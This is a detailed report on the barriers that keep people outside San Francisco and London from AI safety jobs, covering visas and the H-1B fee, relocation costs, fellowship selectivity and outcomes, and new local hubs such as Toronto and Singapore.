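AI agents that write code and run experiments now do some of the work that a researcher once needed colleagues for. Farquhar and Shah let candidates use coding agents in every engineering interview for DeepMind's safety team, and expect that most who choose not to will fail. They write that what matters is mostly "how productive you will be with strong coding agents".

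This could make remote work easier. A researcher in a city with no other safety staff can now build an experiment that might once have needed an engineer nearby. Agents can also review code at any hour, so they may replace some of the feedback that software engineers lost when they sat apart. The data on those engineers predate such tools, so the 22% gap could be smaller today.

Agents could also make remote work harder. If they do most of the coding, people will spend more of their time choosing problems and judging whether a result means anything, and remote collaboration seems weakest for those tasks. This may be temporary, since agents are getting better at those tasks too. No study has yet compared remote and office-based safety researchers who use agents. Employers have not become more open to remote work. Farquhar and Shah still expect most people to be most productive in San Francisco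 or London, and the remote share of Bay Area tech listings fell again between 2025 and 2026, while coding agents were spreading.

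## What stops people outside the hubs from taking these jobs?

Most AI safety employers want staff in an office at least some of the time, so a researcher in Lagos or São Paulo usually needs a work visa before taking a job. Visas are the best-documented barrier and the one applicants can do least about. A lack of money or contacts also keeps out people who could move legally, including some who already live in the country where the job is.

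### American visas

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. An employer has to apply for it, and the job normally has to require a degree. The United States issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Employers usually want more than that, so the government holds a lottery, which they enter in March for jobs that start in October. Someone who receives an offer in April may have to wait 18 months to start, and only if they win a place. A rule that took effect in early 2026 gives higher-paid jobs better odds, which should help frontier labs more than nonprofits.

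Universities and nonprofits whose main work is research can apply outside the lottery at any time of year. A safety nonprofit that qualifies could therefore bring in a foreign researcher months sooner than OpenAI or Anthropic could by this route.

The O-1 visa is for people with "extraordinary ability" and has no annual limit. Applicants without a major prize generally have to meet at least three of eight criteria, which include published work, judging other people's research and high pay. In 2025 an employer could pay $2,805 for a response within 15 working days, so the O-1 can be the fastest route for a researcher with a strong record. But O-1 holders have to work in the field where they have excelled, so a career-changer who spent 15 years in telecoms has most of their evidence in the wrong field.

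Foreign students at American universities can usually work for a year after graduating without an H-1B, and for another two years if their degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This can give an employer three chances to enter them in the H-1B lottery. An American degree is therefore a good route into these jobs for anyone who can pay for one or win funding.

### The $100,000 fee

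In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. Employers had previously paid between $2,000 and $5,000, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). By CBRE's figures, the new fee is more than half of what a typical tech company spends on a Bay Area employee in a year. A frontier lab could pay it for a researcher it badly wanted, but a ten-person nonprofit probably couldn't.

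The fee turned out to be narrower than it first appeared, and it fell mainly on people who had not yet reached the country. Mondaq's *USCIS Clarifies When $100,000 H-1B Fee Is Required, Exempting Most F-1 Students* explains that official guidance the following month limited it to people who were abroad without a valid H-1B, or who were in the country but could not switch to H-1B status from there. An employer would therefore pay for someone hired from abroad but not for a foreign student already in the United States, as Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Guidance May Bring Relief for Employers* notes. Renewals were also exempt. The guidance made no exception for universities and nonprofits exempt from the H-1B lottery, and the government said it would waive the fee only in "extraordinarily rare" cases.

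As of late October 2026, the government could not collect the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the fee in June in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). An appeals court refused in July to suspend the ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). On 18 September, Trump nevertheless extended the fee to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*).

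A judge in California also ruled against the fee on 30 September. IANS's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026) quotes the government's lawyers as saying the California case cannot change the status quo, because the Massachusetts ruling already applies nationwide. Three appeals are pending, and a hearing on the government's request to pause the California case is due on 14 January 2027.

In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a new fee of $103,265 and invited public comments for 30 days. The California judge had found that agencies broke rule-making procedures when they introduced the existing fee, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. The new proposal may avoid that objection because the department published it for comment.

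The proposed charge would apply to every petition that counts towards the annual limit, apparently including those for students already in the country. A lab that hired an Indian graduate of Berkeley would owe $103,265 under the proposal, but nothing extra under Trump's fee. Trump's fee would add $100,000 if a university hired someone directly from Delhi, whereas the proposed charge would not apply. Employers deciding whom to enter in the March 2027 lottery cannot know whether either charge will apply when they file.

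### British visas

Britain has no lottery for skilled work visas, and its Global Talent visa is open to leaders and potential leaders in research, digital technology and the arts. Applicants don't need a job offer, but most need an endorsement from an approved body. Visa holders can change employers freely.

The UK's Skilled Worker visa requires a job offer from a licensed employer. Since July 2025, most new applicants have also needed a salary of at least £41,700, or more in occupations with a higher going rate. A worker who changes employer has to apply again. The government usually decides applications from abroad within about three weeks, though getting an endorsement for the Global Talent visa can add several more.

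For a family, the main cost is Britain's health surcharge, which applicants pay in advance for their whole stay. At the rates set in February 2024, an adult pays £1,035 a year and a child £776, so a couple with one child on five-year visas would owe £14,230 before application fees. Trump's fee is far larger, but the American employer would pay it, while the worker pays the British surcharge unless the employer offers to cover it.

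### Which employers sponsor visas

80,000 Hours tags 12 of its 47 "AI safety & policy" entries as offering visa sponsorship. All 12 have an American or British region tag, and two, GovAI and Apollo Research, have both.

| Region tag | AI safety entries | Entries tagged for visa sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| US West Coast | 23 | 9 |
| US East Coast | 16 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 4 |
| Europe outside the UK | 7 | 0 |

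Only a quarter of the entries have the visa-sponsorship tag, but they had 162 of the 274 open roles (59%), partly because the three frontier labs all sponsor visas and hire a lot of people. Outside the labs, sponsoring employers had 67 of 179 roles (37%).

The visa sponsorship tag applies to the employer, so it does not guarantee sponsorship for every job, and a missing tag is only weak evidence that an employer refuses to sponsor. Even so, the difference between the American coasts is large. The only East Coast entry with the tag is GovAI, which also works in London and may sponsor visas mainly there. Foreigners seem to have a much better chance of getting technical work in California than policy work in Washington.

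### Do visas deter researchers?

The best survey on this dates from September and October 2019, well before the new fee. For *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed the survey. Among those living outside the United States, 58% thought they had at least a one-in-four chance of moving there within three years. The figures were 35% for Britain, 28% for Canada and 25% for Switzerland.

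The survey also asked respondents whether visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good AI research in the country where they lived. In the United States 69% thought so, compared with 44% in Britain and 29% in Canada. In Switzerland, China, Germany and France the figure was between 10% and 18%. Most of these national samples were small. Britain's had 54 people, so its true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

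The country with the worst reputation for visas was also the most popular destination. When asked what mattered in a decision to move, 91% of respondents chose professional opportunities and 47% chose ease of immigration. Visas probably affect which researchers get there more than where they want to go. The survey can't show how many fail to get there, because it covered people who had already published at elite conferences and would find an O-1 visa easier to get than most.

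Since then, tighter visa rules have also affected where companies put jobs. Reuters reports that large users of H-1B visas, including Google's parent company, Alphabet, have moved to expand in India. That may help Indian engineers in general, but DeepMind's safety team still recruits mainly for San Francisco and London.

### Citizenship and security clearance

Many government jobs are closed to foreigners, even those with the right to work. American federal agencies can generally hire only citizens into the civil service, and normally only citizens can hold a security clearance. 80,000 Hours listed 15 open roles in the US government and 26 in US policy fellowships, some of which place people in government, for a combined 15% of all the open roles. The citizenship rules may also help explain why so few East Coast employers have the sponsorship tag, since a think tank whose staff often move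 into government has less reason to recruit people who can't work there.

The European AI Office generally hires citizens of EU countries. The British civil service accepts Irish and Commonwealth citizens who have the right to work in Britain, as well as some other Europeans. The UK AI Security Institute has also invited people outside these groups to apply.

Security clearance can be a bigger obstacle than nationality because it depends on years of residence. The institute's biology post requires two levels of clearance. Someone who moved to London this month would usually have to wait until the end of 2031 for the lower level and until about 2036 for the higher one. The institute does not require clearance for every post.

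### The cost of moving

A short fellowship is a common way into the field, but it can be expensive for someone with a family and an established career. Suppose an engineer with one child takes home $7,000 a month and gets a place on a three-month fellowship in the Bay Area. The stipend is $6,000 a month after tax. Three months is too short to give up the family home, so the engineer keeps it and rents a second one for $4,000 a month. Childcare costs $2,400 a month instead of the usual $1,000, and flights cost $2,000.

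These figures and the London ones below are invented. Rent, childcare and the stipend are all a quarter lower in the London figures. The last column is for an engineer with the same salary who already lives in London.

| Cost over three months | Moves to the Bay Area | Moves to London | Already lives in London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost pay, after the stipend | $3,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Second home | $12,000 | $9,000 | $0 |
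| Extra childcare | $4,200 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Flights | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Total | $21,200 | $20,900 | $7,500 |

London is cheaper in this example, but the lower stipend cancels out almost all the saving. A programme that lowers its stipend to match local prices does little for someone still paying for a home elsewhere. Free housing would help far more, since the second home makes up over half the cost of moving to the Bay Area.

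The engineer may also be out of work for a while after the fellowship. Four months without pay would cost $28,000, more than the fellowship itself would cost in either city. Someone already living in London would lose that money too, so changing careers would carry much of the same financial risk even if the field had jobs in every city. Distance adds to the risk, particularly if the engineer has to pay for a second home while looking for work or has a visa that ends with the fellowship.

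Students can take this kind of risk more easily. They usually have lower salaries to give up and no children to move, and a summer fellowship may fit between terms.

### Contacts, language and career stage

Some people have the right to work and enough savings but still can't find a way in. In a 2026 essay, a Russian-speaking editor who now lives in the United States and came to AI safety after fifteen years in the media argues that the usual route suits young, English-speaking academics who are free to move. On this route, newcomers take courses, go to events, publish something, volunteer and eventually become well known enough for someone to pay them. A mid-career person has to do all this in the evenings after work.

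The editor thinks that people can partly make up for a lack of recognised credentials. An employer who knows nothing about a degree from Kazan can still judge a well-designed test of an AI model. Contacts are harder to make alone, because newcomers often hear about projects and trustworthy organisations through informal conversations. Many of the main conferences are in the United States or Britain, and people who watch online can see the talks but miss the corridor conversations that lead to jobs.

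Language is a problem even for people who speak English well. Writers in AI safety tend to state how confident they are, list their assumptions and separate strong claims from weak ones. These habits are useful, but they are also conventions that people trained elsewhere may not share. Readers may mistake a difference in style for careless reasoning when a writer has learned to show authority through a confident synthesis.

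The essay's main claim is that these barriers combine, so removing one may change little while the others remain. A travel grant, for example, does not help someone who has no contacts and can't leave a job. Whether this is true across the field depends on how many people face several barriers at once. Suppose 100 people outside the hubs would be good at these jobs. If all of them lack both money and contacts, travel grants bring in nobody, but if 40 lack only money, the same grants could bring in 40. The essay rests on one person's experience, as the editor acknowledges, and nobody has counted how many people face one barrier and how many face several.

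If the barriers do reinforce each other, help that removes several at once would make sense. The editor suggests small, paid, part-time projects. A ten-hour evaluation task done from home would provide some income, work to show employers, and at least one person in the field who could vouch for that work.

In interviews, thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, policy and law described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. One applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Some employers hold tests in person over several days, which is harder for candidates who need a visa or time off to attend.

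Nine candidates did not know which signs of ability employers looked for. Five people on the hiring side described questions about a candidate's values that in practice rewarded familiarity with the community, such as attending its events or using its vocabulary. Someone in Berkeley can learn these things socially. Seven of the career-changers no longer felt able to keep investing in the attempt, while five had started building something of their own.

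The interviewers spoke to 18 career-changers, most of whom had responded to an earlier article about problems with hiring. People who found a job quickly had less reason to respond. The interviewers did not separate people who had found work in the field from those still trying, or compare people inside and outside the hubs. Slow hiring and poor feedback affect applicants in San Francisco too. The interviews therefore suggest that the field is hard for experienced people from other fields to enter, but they are weaker evidence that distance is the reason.

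### Why employers prefer people they can see and check

Employers have good reasons for much of this caution. Dozens of safety organisations have five or fewer staff, so one bad hire can make up a fifth of the team. If the hire moved from abroad, the employer may also have paid for a visa and relocation. Dismissal is also harsher for these workers, because someone on an H-1B normally has only 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Employers also want newcomers in the office, where they get more feedback from colleagues.

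Large numbers of applications encourage employers to take shortcuts. One organisation in the interviews received 670 for a single post, which would take 56 hours to read at five minutes each. Recruiters also complained of applications written by AI, including CVs that matched the advertisement too closely to be genuine. In one case, applicants could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs. Employers can narrow the field quickly by favouring applicants with a recommendation from a trusted colleague or a place on a well-known fellowship. This helps people who already have contacts, and the fellowships turn most applicants away.

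Work tests may be fairer to outsiders than CVs. One employer found that some candidates with impressive experience did surprisingly badly in trials, while one whose background was a less obvious match did very well. A short, paid online test would let an unknown candidate in Nairobi show their ability without travelling. But it would not show how well they work with a team over months, which some employers most want to know, or get them a visa.

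How much the field loses by shutting people out depends on the job. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance immediately. An employer like this loses little by choosing someone nearby, even if that is unfair to an equally good candidate abroad. But other posts stay empty for months, and some employers would rather leave a job open than risk hiring the wrong person. A wider search and a faster decision could help fill those posts and get work done that nobody is doing now.

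## Do courses and fellowships open the field to people elsewhere?

Free courses and part-time projects let people start in AI safety from almost anywhere, but the later steps usually require a move. MATS, the best-known full-time fellowship, takes place in Berkeley and London, and most jobs are in the same few hubs. A programme can therefore bring someone from Manila into the field without creating any jobs there.

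### From an online course to a job

The usual route into AI safety research has four steps: an introductory course, a part-time project, a full-time fellowship and a job.

BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses that it calls the main entry point to the field. Its *Technical AI Safety* course is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Groups of about eight meet on Zoom, with sessions in many time zones. Over 10,000 people have taken one of its courses, according to its *About us* page. The first 3,500 came from 110 countries (*Course website consolidation*).

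SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for three months. Everyone works remotely, and mentees choose to give between 5 and 20 hours a week. The mentees are volunteers, according to SPAR's *Mentor* listing, and many have never done research before. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, says the program had 309 mentees in 55 countries in autumn 2025.

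MATS is full-time and in person. Its autumn 2026 fellows work in Berkeley or London, according to the listing *MATS Autumn 2026*. It pays them $5,000 a month for ten weeks and covers their housing, meals and travel.

| | BlueDot course | SPAR | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Online | Online | Berkeley or London |
| Length | 30 hours | Three months, part-time | Ten weeks, full-time |
| Pay | None | None | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
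| Intake | Over 10,000 since 2022, all courses | 309 in autumn 2025 | 126 offers in summer 2026 |
| Possible from home | Yes | Yes | No |

Participants have to move at the third step. An engineer in Nairobi can take the course and finish a SPAR project in the evenings without giving up a job, but MATS requires ten weeks abroad. Housing, often the largest cost of such a stay, is free. The short length also helps with visas. MATS told applicants for an earlier cohort that people from visa-waiver countries could stay in the United States for 90 days, while others needed a visitor visa that could take much longer to get. A fellow who then receives a job offer in California still needs a work visa.

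Few people seem to take every step in order. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships on LinkedIn and found that only 12.4% had done another AI safety fellowship beforehand. Of the 218 MATS alumni in the data, 13 had gone directly from SPAR to MATS or from MATS to SPAR. The true numbers are probably higher, because people are less likely to list less competitive programmes on their profiles, and SPAR has grown a lot since many of them took part. Still, most fellows apparently came from a university or another job rather than from an earlier step. Someone far from a hub can finish the first two steps and still not reach the third.

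### How hard the fellowships are to get into

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field, says that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Zurek's own research on this was unpublished at the time. Pivotal, one of these fellowships, gives its usual rate as around 3% and says similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%.

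MATS is less selective than that, but it has become much harder to get into. It accepted 33% of applicants in its first open application round, in summer 2022. In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of 2,203 applicants, or 5.7% (MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*). It had received only 878 completed applications in the winter of 2024–25 (MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*).

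SPAR, the main remote alternative to the in-person fellowships, also turned away most applicants in autumn 2025. It accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to between six and ten, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. One project received 249 applications and another received five. SPAR is growing, though, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people for a later round.

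Many people apply to several programmes, which improves their chances of getting into one. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten fellowships would have a 26% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. The real figure is lower because an application that fails at one programme will often fail at the next for the same reasons. Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on the MATS application alone, including a work test, and not getting in. Later applications can reuse some answers, but this is still a lot of unpaid work for someone with a full-time job.

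Zurek expects between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the entire field in September 2025. Zurek does not name the programmes included. If they include SPAR, which runs two rounds a year with more than 400 mentees in each, a third or more of the people counted work part-time from home.

Fellowships might not admit many more people if they had funding for more places. Zurek found that many take fewer participants than they have room for, which suggests that they are unwilling to lower their standards to fill every place.

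### Applicants without contacts

The summer 2026 selection at MATS gives some idea of how much contacts matter. Applicants could name two referees, and mentors later drew up ranked shortlists. According to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors shortlisted 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of the rest.

The second figure makes the gap look larger than it is because it includes 412 people with no referee on record, often because MATS had turned them down before they finished the application. Without them, the rate for applicants whose referees all worked elsewhere is 8.9%, which is still less than half the first figure.

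The referee's opinion may explain only part of this. Anyone who can name a referee at a safety organisation has probably worked with someone there, and mentors may care more about that experience than about the reference. Among applicants who reached the final stage of the empirical research track, the type of referee only weakly predicted who was shortlisted. Someone who knew only the referee types of a randomly chosen shortlisted applicant and a randomly chosen rejected one would correctly guess which was which about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 189 people shortlisted across all tracks, 140 had no referee at a safety organisation.

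So contacts help, but most people who do well at MATS don't have that kind of contact. The analysis still recommends making it easier for mentors to see which applicants have a referee in the field. This could speed up selection, but would probably also widen the advantage of people who already know someone in the field.

Career-changers seem to fare worse. Mentors shortlisted only 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI. Some of these applicants may have lacked research experience, but a programme that wants people from other professions should check whether its mentors can recognise such applicants' strengths.

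Applying again seems to help. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among those who reached the last stage of the empirical track, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. Presumably, some returning applicants had improved and weaker applicants had not reapplied. Spending another year trying is easier for people with savings, or with friends in the field who say that a rejection was a near miss.

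Rejection is often a near miss, or at least a poor measure of ability. MATS (2026) found that across three cohorts, the information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Coding test scores predicted admission but had almost no relation to those ratings. Only admitted fellows were rated, and all had passed a demanding selection, so the same information might be better at separating good applicants from bad ones than good from excellent. Even so, MATS and similar programmes must be turning away many people who would have done well.

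An arbitrary rejection hurts someone in Kampala more than someone in Berkeley, who has other ways to meet researchers. Zurek suggests that programmes could tell strong candidates how close they came, recommend them to similar fellowships or, with permission, share their applications. These steps would take little effort and would help isolated applicants most.

People who don't want to do research have fewer ways into the field, because the fellowships select strongly for research skills and few programmes train operations staff or field-builders. Zurek concludes that personal connections are probably the most promising route to a first job for such people, which again favours those who live in a hub. Zurek entered the field through Astra, a fellowship with a track for field-builders, which provided six months in the Bay Area, a mentor and an introduction to the community. Zurek "can't imagine"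 becoming a field-builder from outside without a similar chance.

### A shortage of senior people

The field has plenty of junior researchers and too few people to supervise them. Zurek describes strong demand for experienced researchers, research managers and senior operations staff. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and found that this shortage makes employers even more selective. An organisation with nobody free to train a newcomer will look for someone who can work alone from the start.

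Recent progress in AI is pushing employers further in the same direction, and Zurek expects them to need fewer and fewer junior staff. Coding agents are the likely reason, since they now do much of the routine work that once justified hiring a beginner. If so, many people could finish a fellowship just as the jobs it prepares them for are disappearing. They would still have learned to use the agents, which might let a good newcomer work at a higher level sooner, but an agent cannot give them the judgement about which projects fail that comes from ten years of experience.

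The shortage of experienced people gives employers a reason to look beyond the hubs, since every large city has experienced professionals. But these are also the people who would usually have to give up the most to spend ten weeks in Berkeley. An in-person fellowship with a junior stipend mostly attracts people at the stage of life the field already has enough of. A part-time remote project suits a senior engineer in São Paulo better, but SPAR doesn't pay, and its mentees work under a mentor, which may not appeal to someone used to leading a team.

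A shortage of mentors also limits how far remote training can expand. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, which would be hard to sustain at ten times the size. SPAR's mentors can live anywhere, but most of the employers Kairos names for them, such as Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, have their main offices in the hubs. A new researcher in Africa may therefore depend on someone in London who mentors in their spare time.

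Zurek also found 15 to 20 fellowships for policy and governance. Most of that work is in capital cities, so people who finish these fellowships will find it harder to avoid moving, however senior they are.

### Do fellows stay in AI safety?

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. Clay also found a rate of about 80% across nine fellowships, including MATS. Clay calls this result "directional" because it came from a quick exercise with AI tools and personal judgement, without a formal definition of working in AI safety. The sample also covers only people who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to do so.

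These rates are high, but we can't tell from them how many people the fellowships brought into the field. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows work in AI safety two years later. If 70 of them would have done so without the fellowship, the programme added 10 people, but if only 20 would have, it added 60. Fellowships choose applicants who already have skill and commitment, so we would expect a high rate even if the programme taught them nothing.

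In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 alumni (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, which makes it harder still to credit any single programme. Among alumni of ERA, the fellowship in Cambridge, 20% did another one afterwards, compared with 7% of MATS alumni. If someone went from ERA to MATS and then to a job, both programmes could count that job as a success. A second fellowship may also be worth having, since some people need six months of funded work to change careers and others need three.

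Surveys of alumni provide more direct evidence, but they rely on people's guesses about what would have happened otherwise. In 2024 MATS surveyed its first four cohorts, and 72 people replied, 46% of those eligible. MATS reported that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" could mean anything from a slim chance to a substantial one, and people who would not have published without MATS might still have had careers in the field.

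A later survey, in 2025, asked alumni how MATS had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor (MATS). The last three are what outsiders most often lack, so a fellowship could make a bigger difference to someone from Lagos than to a Berkeley graduate who already knows many people in the field. The answers could also mean that employers use MATS as a filter, in which case fellows gain partly because equally good applicants who were rejected lose out. The 123 respondents chose to take part and are probably more successful than the average alum.

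A better estimate would compare fellows with applicants who almost got in. In summer 2026, MATS put 63 people on its waiting list. If those who never got a place are doing safety work in 2028 nearly as often as the fellows ranked closest to them, the programme had little effect on careers. The comparison would be imperfect because the group is small and some of the 63 will join other fellowships. MATS has been looking for someone to do this kind of work. *Impact Analyst*, its job advertisement, lists impact evaluation and causal inference among the useful skills.

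The 80% rate is unlikely to hold for everyone finishing in 2026. If it did, between 1,600 and 2,000 people would enter the field. A year earlier, the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, and it had taken three years to grow by 700. Some people do two programmes and some fellows already had safety jobs, but the field would still have to grow far faster than before. The organisations on the 80,000 Hours list had 274 open roles in November. Zurek also sees reasons to expect lower rates at short or remote programmes, which are the most accessible to people elsewhere.

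According to a copy of BlueDot's homepage kept by Longterm Wiki, 25% of graduates report landing "impactful roles" within six months. Applied to 10,000 people, that would be 2,500, but BlueDot says only that "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well. Both claims can be true if many people never finish the course, or if an impactful role need not be in AI. Either way, most people who take an online course do not end up with an AI safety job.

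### Where fellows end up

So far, there is only indirect evidence on whether these programmes spread the field, which depends on where people live before and after them. Clay's published results do not include locations, but LinkedIn profiles usually do, so someone could extend the dataset to compare each person's city before the fellowship with their city two years later.

Participants come from many countries, but their known destinations are much less varied. MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half its fellows are international. More than 40% of the first cohort of the Anthropic Fellows Program went on to full-time jobs at Anthropic, where most staff live in the Bay Area. Pivotal's 129 alumni have gone to employers such as the UK AI Security Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and DeepMind. A few have started doctorates outside London and California, at EPFL in Switzerland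 or the Max Planck institutes. These lists name the best-known destinations and contain little information about the people who went home.

Like many of its students, BlueDot has moved towards the field's hubs. It began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, moved to London in 2023 and made San Francisco its headquarters in 2026. It invited people in London to a farewell because most of its staff were leaving for California (BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Leaving Party*). Because it teaches over Zoom, it could have stayed where it was. BlueDot now also runs in-person programmes to give people "the context and connections" they need to get started, which suggests that it sees limits to online courses.

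On this evidence, the programmes probably draw more people into the hubs than they help to start careers elsewhere. That is a failure only if the aim is to spread jobs beyond the hubs. When a researcher from Indonesia gets a job in London, the researcher and the field both benefit, even though London's share of the jobs rises. People who can't or don't want to leave lose out, and perhaps so do the places that trained the researchers who left.

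### Programmes aimed at people outside the hubs

Some programmes look for people in neglected places and help them move. Impact Academy's *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025!* invited scientists and engineers from anywhere to spend three to six months, fully funded, at an established organisation. The partners included the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Conjecture and the UK AI Security Institute, all in Berkeley or London. Fellows also received coaching, and those who did well could stay on full-time.

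This design deals with money, contacts and credentials together, but it cannot remove the visa barrier. Impact Academy offered fellows with visa delays a desk in a shared office at an AI safety hub while they waited, so they would still be working among other safety researchers. It also offered $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. That could bring in people its staff would never have met, if the referrers know people outside the existing community.

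Other programmes bring the training to the participants. A research fellowship in Cape Town, run with the University of Cape Town and AI Safety South Africa, was Africa's first in cooperative AI, according to its funder. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can work together. The fellowship adapted the methods of PIBBSS, an established fellowship (Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*). ILINA in Kenya and Black in AI Safety and Ethics also aim to bring in groups that the main fellowships reach poorly.

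TARA is a 14-week course for people who can't move or pause their careers. Participants meet on Saturdays in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo or Singapore and study the same technical material as ARENA, a well-known AI safety course. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reported that TARA had accepted about 75 people for the first round of 2026 and had nine places left. TARA needs fewer teaching staff because its assistants work online, each with about 26 participants in two cities. This lets participants study with people in their own city even if the assistants, whose expertise is scarce, live elsewhere.

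ML4Good runs eight-day residential camps for about 20 people. Its autumn 2026 camps were in Britain and France, and another was planned in East Asia. Participants pay for their own travel, though those in need can get some help, and eight days is short enough to take as holiday. Such camps need not cost much more than remote training. Kairos says the in-person workshops it took over in 2026 cost about as much per participant as SPAR, which is remote.

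One reader of Zurek's review complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few programmes open to everyone are for technical people. The second point is too strong, since SPAR takes applicants with backgrounds in law, economics and public policy. The first is harder to answer, because the 80,000 Hours list had no AI safety employer with a tag for Asia, Africa or Latin America. People who finish TARA in Manila have new skills and a dozen or so colleagues nearby, but to work in the field full-time, most will have to find one of the few remote jobs, persuade a funder to pay for something local, or leave.

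## Can local communities and new hubs spread the work?

Local groups have helped people outside the hubs start working on AI safety, but many of their members work remotely for employers elsewhere, and others leave. London, the clearest example of a second technical hub, had a frontier lab long before it had a shared office for safety researchers. New offices are fairly cheap and probably worth trying in a few more cities, though an office without employers nearby is unlikely to become a hub.

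### Shared offices in the established hubs

Small safety organisations, independent researchers and fellowship programmes share offices in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, charges some teams for space and also employs people. It offers experienced professionals a year-long salaried residency to pursue their own projects, while its visiting fellows keep their existing jobs and work from Berkeley for a time.

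Mox opened in San Francisco in February 2025. According to Mox's *An incubator & community space in SF*, it hosted 377 events in its first year and ended the year with 183 members, 15 private offices and a team of five. It was spending about $1.2 million a year and had earned about $600,000, with grants making up the rest. Some of its tenants are ordinary tech start-ups. Austin Chen, who started Mox, says that looking for ways to pay the bills, such as leasing offices to these companies, takes time that could go to obvious projects like social events for safety researchers.

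The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023. Its early tenants included Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and the technical course ARENA. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted £640,000 over two years for the office (*London Initiative for Safe AI*) and added £1,268,000 in March 2025.

Having employers in the same building can help newcomers find jobs. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, ARENA's director writes that sharing offices with MATS fellows and other safety organisations helped participants make useful contacts. Several later joined employers such as Apollo Research and Leap Labs, which have both been LISA tenants. This is a tenant's testimonial, so it doesn't show how many would have found those jobs anyway.

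These offices also help people who live elsewhere. Mox lets staff from 19 partner organisations, including the fully remote Epoch AI, drop in for free. It also plans to host foreign researchers on J-1 visas, which are US visas for cultural and professional exchanges. For someone who can travel but can't emigrate, a few weeks at such an office may be more useful than a small office in their own country.

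### Toronto, Singapore and Cape Town

Trajectory Labs has run a shared office in downtown Toronto since January 2025. About 30 people use it for free, and it hosts several events a week. Its full-time safety workers are mostly independent or work remotely for nonprofits; the examples in its announcement include a researcher at Epoch AI and another at FAR.AI. The other members include students, volunteers and people changing careers. Open Philanthropy gave C$359,100 (about US$250,000) for the office and events. The announcement gives no count of people who found jobs through the group, but it shows that a city can have a community of safety researchers whose employers are mostly elsewhere.

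The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) began in much the same way. At its launch, it invited talks from members who worked for Truthful AI, FAR.AI, Apart Research and The Future Society, none of them Singaporean organisations. Manifund's funding proposal *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)* describes a four-week course at the hub for 12 people, with a minimum budget of $15,304, or about $1,275 each. The organisers hoped to place graduates at Singapore's government AI safety institute or at laboratories abroad.

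SASH has since become more ambitious. *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship Applications Open* advertised a residential programme from September to December 2026, with housing, travel and a stipend of S$5,000 a month. It is too early to know where the fellows will work. They had to relocate to Singapore, so a new hub can impose the same burden on outsiders as an old one.

In July 2026 FAR.AI opened its first office outside the United States, also in Singapore. *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) mentions existing work with two government agencies and the National University of Singapore. The press release gives no staff numbers, but FAR.AI already had people in the city, and its decision to commit to Singapore is the kind of step that could turn a community into a hub.

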